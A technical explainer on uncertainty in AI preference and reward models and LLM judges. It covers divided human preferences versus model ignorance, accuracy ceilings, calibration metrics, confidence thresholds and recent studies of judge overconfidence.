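A probability of 0.6 that answer A is preferred to answer B can mean that 60% of people prefer A. It can also reflect the model's uncertainty about which answer people prefer. For example, everyone might agree about each pair, but A might be the favourite in only 60% of the pairs that the model can't distinguish from this one. Both kinds of 0.6 are perfectly calibrated against a randomly chosen person's vote, so a reliability diagram can't separate them.

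Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer A, which the model knows only roughly, and let $Y$ be 1 if the next person chooses A. The variance of that choice has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{divided preferences}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(p)}_{\text{model ignorance}}.$$

Three very different situations give the same probability and the same total:

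| What the model can infer about the share | Divided preferences | Model ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| It is 40% or 80%, with equal chances | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| It is 100% (60% chance) or 0% (40% chance) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

More data reduces the uncertainty in a model's estimate of how many people prefer each option, but it doesn't reduce disagreement among those people. If 60% of people prefer A, a poll of 10 people estimates that share with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and a poll of 1,000 with a standard error of 1.5 points. The next person's choice is as hard to predict after the second poll as after the first. Collecting more labels therefore makes sense when the estimate is uncertain, but does little when people disagree, in which case it might be better to ask users what they want.

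Uncertainty caused by disagreement between people is irreducible only for a given amount of information about the person and the task. A model that knows a user likes short answers can predict that user's choice better than it could from the population share alone. A split vote also doesn't always show that people hold opposing views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on context, and others reflect no preference at all.

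### The ceiling on accuracy

When people are divided, even a perfect model will often disagree with an individual label. Its best strategy is to predict the majority's choice every time, which gives an accuracy of

$$\text{ceiling} = E[\max(q, 1-q)].$$

If people split 95 to 5 on half of the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, a model can agree with a randomly chosen person at most 77.5% of the time. On the same pairs, two randomly chosen people agree only 71% of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgement.

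The ceiling is easy to overestimate when there are few raters. Take a pair on which people are evenly split, so the true ceiling is 50%. Among three raters, at least two must agree, and the majority's share averages 75%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels, avoids this by splitting the raters into two groups and using one group's labels to determine the best prediction and the other's to test it. If a classifier still beats the estimated ceiling by more than chance would explain, the method treats this as a sign of a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance.

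*CAPE* (2025), which argues for training on verification instead of preferences, puts disagreement on subtle tasks at 30% to 50% and concludes that better models and more data can't raise the ceiling this sets on performance. That is roughly true of accuracy against single labels, but a model's probabilities can still improve after its accuracy reaches the ceiling. If people split 60 to 40 between two responses, predicting 0.95 for the more popular one gives the same accuracy as predicting 0.60, but it is a much worse estimate of the share of people who prefer it.

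### Why people disagree, and why reward models miss it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people graded both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 as divided, meaning that people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

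They then sorted samples of divided pairs by the causes of disagreement. One pair can have several causes, and these were the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
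| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The percentages are rough, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples independently. Still, the results contradict the usual assumption that the minority vote is simply a mistake. Developers who keep only the majority label lose information about which pairs people disagree on.

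Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, using either majority labels or all labels. With majority labels from MultiPref, the model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where people agreed and 0.66 on pairs that most people called a tie. Training on all labels lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.58. But in both cases, the probabilities on divided pairs resembled those on agreed pairs. The model trained on all labels had apparently learned that labels are noisy in general, but not which pairs people disagree about.

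A second test was whether small margins identify pairs with strongly divided preferences. AUROC here is the chance that a random such pair gets a higher disagreement score than a random pair on which people agree. Accuracy is measured against every annotator's label.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
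| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five grades | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, so their margins tended to be larger on divided pairs. This may be because answers that divide people often differ visibly in length or format, and the models have learned to score those features.

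The last two models in the table predict a distribution of opinion for each answer instead of one score. The mean-and-variance model can give two answers similar average scores while predicting that opinions of them vary widely. It matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry models and was better at finding divided pairs, but its AUROC of about 0.6 on that task is still too low to rely on.

LLM judges have a similar problem. With a standard evaluation prompt, a judge declared a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (73.8%) as on pairs where they agreed (73.1%). This can distort benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used their grade-distribution model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the answer that complied.

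### Training on the distribution of preferences

An LLM judge can state a preference probability directly, without separate scores or the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B to state the share of people who would prefer the second of two answers. They compared two ways of using about 50,000 labels. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and taught the judge to write the observed share. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one label each and a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. The average reward is highest when the judge states the share, even though a single label can't show it.

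The table shows the results on 1,000 new prompts with ten labels each. Squared error compares the judge's probability with the observed share, and agreement is measured against the majority label.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: agreement | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 | 78% | 0.182 | 0.185 | 67% |
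| Token probability | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 74% |
| Token probability, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest squared error for both models, but temperature scaling came close on Gemma and had a slightly lower ECE. A squared error of 0.076 still corresponds to a typical gap of 28 percentage points between the stated probability and the observed share. Sampling noise from using only ten labels explains at most a third of that squared error.

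Li and colleagues conclude that a budget is better spent on many prompts with one label each than on fewer prompts with ten labels each. This is plausible, but the two groups also used different training methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. If a judge gives A a 70% chance when A comes first, it should still give A 70% when B comes first. Qwen chose the same winner in both orders 50% of the time before reinforcement learning and 90% of the time after. Order can't affect a reward model that scores each answer separately.

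The largest limitation is that the labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. On a separate set of 1,000 comparisons by human experts, the trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is evidence that the judge is accurate, but not that its probabilities match the share of real people who prefer each option.

Another approach is to predict a distribution of grades for each answer and derive the preference from it. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses its token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9. If $p_A(s)$ is the probability that answer A deserves a score of $s$, then

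$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_B(t).$$

If answer A has a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 3, while answer B is certain to score 5, the probability that A is preferred is 0.6. A's two possible scores could represent two groups of people with different tastes, but a wide distribution could equally come from the model's uncertainty about an answer's quality, because the training comparisons record only which answer won.

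In a second training stage, the researchers labelled answers as bad, normal or good and taught the model to put its probability on 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 respectively. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, ECE was 26.7% for the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% after the second stage. These figures measure calibration about an answer's quality level, not about which of two answers people prefer. Accuracy at choosing the better answer on the same benchmark fell from 91.3% to 88.9% in the second stage.

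Labels of individual answers can also help mean-and-variance models. Comparisons alone don't determine the scale of such a model. For example, scores of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same choices as scores of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two yes-or-no labels per answer are enough to determine the scale. One label records whether the answer's quality is above a low threshold, and the other whether it is above a high one.

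Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the lower and a 50% chance of passing the higher. Under a normal distribution, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2. An answer with chances of 98% and 50% has the same mean but a standard deviation of only about 1, so opinions of it vary less.

These labels raised a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.4% to 83.8% and lowered its Brier score from 0.169 to 0.141 when it was trained on one set of human preferences. With MultiPref as the training data, the same method did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry at predicting human preferences in another benchmark. The extra labels came from a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so some of the gain may come from that model's judgement and not from a better treatment of disagreement. How strongly people preferred the winner is a cheaper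 source of extra information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that training on such graded comparisons improves calibration and makes the model less confident on subtle pairs.

### Estimating uncertainty about the score

A distribution of opinion describes how much people differ. Measuring the uncertainty in the model's score instead means estimating how much the score would change if the model had learned from the data in another equally reasonable way. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares three families of methods for doing this.

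An ensemble consists of several reward models, or several small scoring networks on top of one language model, trained from different random starting points. The average of their scores is the prediction $r$, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty $u$. The scores need a common zero point. If one member gives two answers scores of 1.0 and 0.2 and another gives them 5.0 and 4.2, both predict the same preference, but the spread of the scores wrongly suggests a large disagreement. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. Members can also share the same mistake, which becomes a serious problem when another model is trained to maximise their scores.

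Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single model. It switches off a random part of the network's last internal representation, computes the score, and repeats this several times with different parts switched off. The average of these scores again gives $r$, and their spread gives $u$.

A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. If $z$ is the list of features that the language model computes for an answer, then the score and its uncertainty are

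$$r = \theta^\top z, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top.$$

Here $\theta$ is the best estimate of the weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours small weights before it uses any data. If there is only one feature, $\lambda = 1$, and the two answers in every training pair differ by 1, then $H = n + 1$ after $n$ pairs. The uncertainty for an answer with $z = 1$ falls from 1 with no data to 0.1 after 99 pairs. If a feature never differed between the two answers in training, the uncertainty about its weight would not fall.

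*RewardUQ* uses this version because updating it takes little compute. Here $H$ depends on the features and not on which answer people chose, so $u$ measures how much relevant data the model was trained on and is the same whether people agreed or disagreed.

Some methods estimate model uncertainty separately from ambiguity in people's preferences. The model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents model uncertainty with random last-layer weights and ambiguity with another random variable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates model uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble and ambiguity from repeated human annotations.

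### From score intervals to probability bounds

All the methods in *RewardUQ* put an interval of $r \pm \beta u$ around each score, where $\beta$ sets the width. Take two answers with scores of 1.0 and 0.2, each plus or minus 0.3. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. Its lower bound combines the lowest plausible score for A with the highest for B, and its upper bound does the opposite:

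$$\sigma(0.7 - 0.5) = 0.55, \qquad \sigma(1.3 - (-0.1)) = 0.80.$$

Even the lower bound is above 0.5, so the model's prediction that most people prefer A is fairly certain, although it also predicts that 31% prefer B. If each score were uncertain by 0.5, the bounds would be 0.45 and 0.86, a range that includes the possibility that most people prefer B.

These bounds are cautious because they assume that the two scores are wrong in opposite directions. If the errors were independent, the corresponding interval for the margin would run from 0.38 to 1.22, and the probability bounds would be 0.59 and 0.77. Similar answers probably have similar errors, which would narrow the range further. With an ensemble, we can measure the spread of the margin directly, without assuming how the two errors are related.

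### How well do the methods work?

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the two score intervals don't overlap. A good method should be confident on many correct predictions and few wrong ones. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of these that are confident. The main score is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}.$$

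For example, a model that is right on 80 of 100 pairs might be confident on 40 of its correct predictions and 4 of its wrong ones. Its score is $40/84 - 4/36 = 0.37$. If it were confident on all 100 pairs, its score would rise to 0.40, even though its confidence would not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The ranking score therefore needs to be read together with calibration.

Calibration measurements must count each pair in both orders, because datasets store the preferred answer first and the recorded outcome is therefore always "the first answer won". If a model gives one answer a 70% chance in each of ten pairs, and people prefer that answer in seven of them, the model is perfectly calibrated on those pairs. In the stored order, however, the model's predicted chance that the first answer wins is 0.7 for seven pairs and 0.3 for three, while the first answer wins all ten.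 ECE is then $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Adding the ten reversed pairs gives ten predictions of 0.7, of which seven come true, and ten of 0.3, of which three come true, so ECE is zero.

A separate measure for the probability bounds counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass, so a low error is weak evidence that the bounds are good.

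The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three training sets and RewardBench as the test. All the methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01 in the calibration results for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models. The smaller model mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and was slightly overconfident when its probabilities were further from 0.5. Ranking scores improved less and less as model size increased, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in larger models.

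The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but an ensemble of small scoring networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model often mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of small networks both keep the language model fixed, so they can use only the features it already computes. They did much better when they started from Skywork models, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from the general Qwen3 models, they did worse than the dropout method and an ensemble that also adjusts the language model's internal layers.

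RewardBench records one preferred answer per pair, so these results can't show whether a probability of 0.6 reflects divided opinion or ignorance. The same limitation applies to a broader test. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers. It extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers by dividing each answer's strength by the total for all four. An answer with a score of 1.0 has a 69% chance of beating one rival with a score of 0.2, but only a 43% chance of being the best against three such rivals.

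The better calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in safety and staying on topic, whereas a small error in mathematics or in following precise instructions can make an otherwise good answer fail completely.

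## Does low confidence pick out the preference predictions that are wrong?

Someone who uses a preference model can drop its least confident predictions, or send them to a stronger model or a person. This helps only if those predictions are wrong more often than the rest. An accuracy-coverage curve can show whether they are.

To draw the curve, sort the predictions from most to least confident and keep only the top part of the list. Coverage is the share of predictions kept. If $y_{(i)}$ is 1 when the $i$-th most confident prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, then keeping the top $k$ of $n$ predictions gives

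$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)}.$$

Here are ten invented comparisons. The last two columns give the result of keeping that row and everything above it.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 100% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 0.91 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 75% |
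| 0.84 | right | 50% | 80% |
| 0.77 | right | 60% | 83% |
| 0.71 | right | 70% | 86% |
| 0.64 | wrong | 80% | 75% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 78% |
| 0.53 | wrong | 100% | 70% |

Dropping the three least confident predictions raises accuracy from 70% to 86%. Dropping three more lowers it to 75%, because the confident error at 0.88 is one of only four predictions left. A perfect ranking would reach 100% accuracy at 70% coverage, while a random ranking would keep accuracy at 70% on average. The AUROC here is 0.76.

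Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the predictions. Calibration matters when someone has to choose a cut-off without labelled examples. With labelled examples, there are better options. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), for example, sets the cut-off so that the error rate stays below a chosen level.

If a second judge handles the dropped cases, the accuracy of the whole system is

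$$\kappa A + (1-\kappa)B,$$

where $\kappa$ is the coverage, $A$ is the first model's accuracy on the cases it keeps and $B$ is the second judge's accuracy on the others. In the example, a second judge that got two of the bottom three right would raise the total from seven to eight out of ten.

### A second look at small margins

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built this kind of second look into a single preference model. CAMEL is a 14-billion-parameter model that first answers with one token, A or B. Its confidence is the margin between the log-probabilities of the two letters:

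$$c = \left|\ln \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}\right|.$$

If the margin is at least 5, the first verdict is final. Otherwise the model writes a short reflection and then a final verdict. In training, the researchers gave the model each pair twice, once with A as the first verdict and once with B, so that it would learn to correct a wrong verdict as well as confirm a right one.

They tested it on RewardBench and two harder benchmarks. RM-Bench contains answers with subtle errors, some of them in a misleadingly impressive style, and JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a subtly incorrect one. Errors were more common at small margins on all three:

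| Benchmark | Share of pairs with margin of 5 or more | Error rate there | Error rate at smaller margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67% | 3% | 19% |
| RM-Bench | 59% | 13% | 37% |
| JudgeBench | 34% | 23% | 43% |

A margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, yet 23% of the JudgeBench verdicts with margins above 5 were wrong. The probability is far too high, but it is still useful for ranking the verdicts.

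Average accuracy over the three benchmarks was 76.8% with the single token alone and 81.1% when the model also reflected on pairs with small margins. The paper's headline figure is 82.9%, with reflection on every pair, so selective reflection achieved about 70% of the gain from reflecting on all of them. The selective version reflected on 33% of RewardBench pairs, 41% of RM-Bench pairs and 66% of JudgeBench pairs, and generated an average of 298, 505 and 1,114 tokens per pair, respectively. A larger reasoning-based reward model generated about 900 tokens on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.

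The best cut-off depends on the benchmark. On RewardBench, reflecting on the 10% of pairs with margins below 3 gave 93.5% accuracy, and reflecting on 74% added less than one percentage point. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.2% as the share of pairs reflected on grew from 17% to 76%. On JudgeBench, accuracy peaked at 67.1% and then fell slightly. These figures are useful only for comparing cut-offs, because some differ from the main results by two or three points.

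The selective version also leaves confident errors uncorrected. Forced reflection would have corrected 385 of the 877 errors with large margins on RM-Bench, but only 10 of 61 on RewardBench, so more reasoning does not always fix these errors.

One of the small-margin cases was a question about how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. The first verdict favoured a refusal over a helpful answer, with a probability of about 53%. The verdict changed after reflection, which took into account that the weapon was part of a game. Most people would agree on which response is better, so the low confidence came from a hasty judgement that a little reasoning could fix.

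### Doubtful is not the same as wrong

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained models using what users write after a chatbot's answer instead of comparisons. It sorted 186,000 examples from real conversations into four levels of satisfaction and trained the models to predict the level. The predicted average level is the answer's score, and the difference between two answers' scores is the margin.

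On RM-Bench pairs whose answers share a writing style, keeping only the predictions with margins above 0.2, about half of the total, raised accuracy to 87%. Accuracy on all predictions was 77.0% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 78.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The paper doesn't specify which version this test used, so the gain was about 9 or 10 points.

The dropped half was therefore still right 67% to 70% of the time. Out of every 100 predictions, the cut-off removed about 16 wrong ones and 34 right ones. CAMEL's small-margin verdicts were also right more often than wrong, even on JudgeBench. So low-confidence predictions are more likely to be wrong than the others, but most are still right. Dropping them makes sense when more data is easy to get, for example when choosing pairs to train another model, but is wasteful when every case needs an answer and no better judge is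 available.

Peng and colleagues also converted margins to probabilities with a fitted logistic curve and measured an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.088 for another reward model. They fitted the curve on half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half, so the result doesn't show how well the curve would work on data from outside the benchmark.

### Fourteen overconfident judges

The best-known evidence against trusting a judge's confidence is *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* by Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), who tested 14 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, on 350 JudgeBench pairs. They compared three measures of confidence: stated confidence, agreement among ten runs, and the token probability of the chosen letter, with the probabilities of A and B rescaled to sum to 1.

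| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

A judge that guessed between two answers would be right half the time, so the 20% accuracy in the last row probably partly reflects errors of another kind, such as output that the software couldn't read. The weakest judges may therefore be less overconfident than they appear.

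Tian and colleagues propose a measure called the TH-Score, which considers only verdicts with very high or very low confidence. By default these are verdicts within 10 points of either end of the scale. If $a$ is the accuracy on these verdicts and $s$ is their share of all verdicts in percent, then

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{a-0.5} - 1\right) \times s.$$

GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in this range and 83.5% of them were right, so the formula gives 15.1. (The published score is 7.55. The published scores are generally about half of what the formula gives.)

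The measure is flawed because it can reward a judge for always stating high confidence. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores $(e^{0.25}-1) \times 100 = 28.4$. A second judge with the same accuracy states 95% on only half of the pairs, where it is right 90% of the time, and scores $(e^{0.4}-1) \times 50 = 24.6$. The second judge scores lower even though its confidence is much more useful.

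The same data show that overconfident judges can still rank their verdicts well. GPT-4.1 was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.26, but it was right on 111 of the 133 pairs where its confidence was in the TH-Score range, and on 110 of the other 217. The top 38% of its verdicts were therefore fairly reliable, while the rest were no better than chance.

In practice, stated confidence takes few distinct values, which limits the choice of threshold. Narrowing the range from 10 points to 5 left only 1% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, and widening it to 15 left 74%, which were 69% accurate. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values on a whole set of film reviews. Weighting the digits of the stated number by their token probabilities produces finer values.

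### Newer judges

Judges have improved a lot on JudgeBench since then. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other recent models, along with JEV, a cheap service that returns only probabilities for the possible verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored 72% in their tests, compared with 63% in the earlier study, which is another reason to doubt the earlier study's low accuracies.

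GPT-6 was right on 93% of the JudgeBench pairs. When its confidence was at least 0.9, only 2% of its verdicts were wrong, and its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91. A confidence cut-off would therefore work well for GPT-6 on this benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 87% of the pairs, but 68% of its errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the same cut-off would miss most of them.

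Reversing the order of the two answers exposes some of these confident errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's original confidence was 0.9 or higher in 52% of the cases where its choice changed with the order. GPT-6 changed 23 choices, all with confidence below 0.9. Averaging Gemini's probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 on the JudgeBench and RewardBench pairs combined, but this requires judging each pair twice.

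JEV is much less accurate than GPT-6 on JudgeBench, but its confidence is good enough to make it a useful first judge. Li and colleagues accepted its verdict when its confidence, averaged over both orders, was at least 0.9, and otherwise used GPT-6's. They chose this cut-off on 96 pairs and tested it on 1,610 others. JEV's low-confidence verdicts made up 31% of the total and contained 85% of its errors. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. GPT-6 had to judge 65% of the JudgeBench pairs, so the saving there was only a third.

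Low confidence can also fail completely to pick out wrong predictions. When JEV judged whether long answers contained made-up facts, without a source to check them against, its accuracy was 54% and its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.50, so no confidence cut-off would have helped separate its right judgments from its wrong ones.

Middling confidence may also carry less information than it seems to. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the stated probability that answer A was better with how often A won, over 490 pairs:

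| Average stated probability of A | How often A won |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.88 | 76% |

Only the first and last rows are far from an even chance. A cut-off that separated 0.69 from 0.43 would be sorting noise.

Keeping only confident verdicts also changes which questions are counted. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time when it gave its highest confidence rating, but no more often than chance when it gave a rating of 2 or 3 out of 5. The paper warns that keeping only verdicts with the top rating would probably favour easier cases. Comparing two chatbots on those verdicts alone could miss differences that appear on hard questions.

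### Predicting what one person will prefer

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models a person's profile and two options, and asked which option the person had chosen and how certain the model was, from 1 to 100. The choices came from PRISM, in which people from 75 countries compared chatbot answers, and OpinionQA, in which Americans answered survey questions. The researchers counted a certainty of 80 or more as high, and repeated the test with shorter profiles.

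These are GPT-4's results, with overall accuracy calculated from the published counts:

| Data and profile | High-confidence predictions | Accuracy, high confidence | Accuracy, other predictions | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, full profile | 120 of 991 | 90% | 70% | 73% |
| PRISM, religion only | 92 of 995 | 88% | 71% | 73% |
| OpinionQA, full profile | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% | 63% |
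| OpinionQA, religion only | 10 of 3,015 | 40% | 59% | 59% |

With full profiles, high-confidence predictions were reliable on both datasets, though they made up only 12% to 16% of cases. But the high confidence had different causes on each dataset. On OpinionQA, it almost disappeared when GPT-4 knew only the person's religion, which is how confidence should respond to missing information. On PRISM, cutting the profile changed almost nothing, and overall accuracy stayed at 73%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to large differences in quality between the two answers. GPT-4 could be confident because nearly everyone would prefer the same answer, so its accuracy on PRISM is weak evidence that it can predict personal taste.

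A confidence cut-off of 80 selected very different shares of each model's predictions. GPT-3.5 gave high confidence to 97% of its OpinionQA predictions, and these were no more accurate than the rest. Command R+ gave high confidence to two of 3,015 predictions. It would have been fairer to compare the models using the same share of each one's predictions, chosen by highest confidence.

On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three people who saw the same profiles as GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. Low confidence on such questions is therefore probably due more to too little information in the profile than to a weak model.

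More detailed information doesn't necessarily make preference predictions accurate. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges had the same research papers and other context as the users of a research tool, and predicted whether those users would like its output. Overall, they did no better than always predicting the most common reaction, though their most confident predictions might have been more accurate than the rest.

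Sometimes the person is also unsure what they will like. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people predicted how they would rate films and then rated them. The correlation between prediction and rating was 0.77 when they were sure and 0.52 when they were unsure. A recommender system's correlations for the same films were 0.59 and 0.35, so it also did worse where people were unsure. Part of the difference is because people are surest about films they expect to love or hate, and extreme ratings are easier to rank. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) suggests that a slow, hesitant choice may show real ambivalence, and calls estimating this kind of uncertainty an open problem.

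### Separating close calls from unfamiliar cases

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, separate the two sources of a middling probability, divided preferences and the model's own ignorance. Their model estimates a raw margin $g$ and a factor $u$, which starts at 1 and grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. The preference probability is

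$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{g}{u}\right).$$

A familiar pair with $g = 0.5$ and $u = 1$ and an unfamiliar pair with $g = 2$ and $u = 4$ both have a probability of 0.62. The first pair is closely matched, while the second would appear to have a clear winner if the model's margin were reliable.

Xu and colleagues send only pairs with a high $u$ to a stronger judge. They argue that a stronger judge adds little on close calls, where people's preferences are uncertain. Selecting pairs by $u$ worked better than selecting the same number at random, but this doesn't prove that $u$ is a better guide than the plain margin.

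Their argument also assumes that a small margin on a familiar pair reflects a real division among people. On JudgeBench one answer is objectively correct, so a small margin means that the judge missed the decisive error, which a stronger judge can often find. Low confidence is also not a reliable sign that people disagree, since the ordinary reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested had, if anything, slightly larger margins on pairs that divided people.

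The cause of low confidence determines what to do next. *Vision* (2026), which discusses assistants that act on a user's behalf, gives the example of window blinds. If the assistant is relying mainly on what most people want, it could ask whether the user usually likes the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it has that information but lacks information about what the user is doing, it could ask whether they are working on a screen right now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, waiting for another reading may be better than interrupting the user.

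## Can a confidence threshold guarantee agreement with human preferences?

Suppose people disagree with five of a judge's 50 most confident verdicts on a set of labelled pairs, a measured error rate of 10%. If the true rate for verdicts this confident were 15%, a sample of 50 would still contain five or fewer errors about 22% of the time. Choosing the threshold on the same pairs makes such an underestimate more likely. Someone who tries many points on the accuracy-coverage curve and keeps the loosest threshold with at most 10% errors will tend to pick one where the measured error rate is below the true rate by chance.

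A finite-sample guarantee makes allowance for this luck, given the number of labels actually available. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced such a guarantee for LLM judges. The user picks a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the method looks for a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

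The threshold depends on which pairs happened to get labels, so it can still be a bad one, but the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

If $n$ labelled pairs pass a threshold and the judge gets $k$ of them wrong, the method calculates the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

$$R^{+} = \max\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

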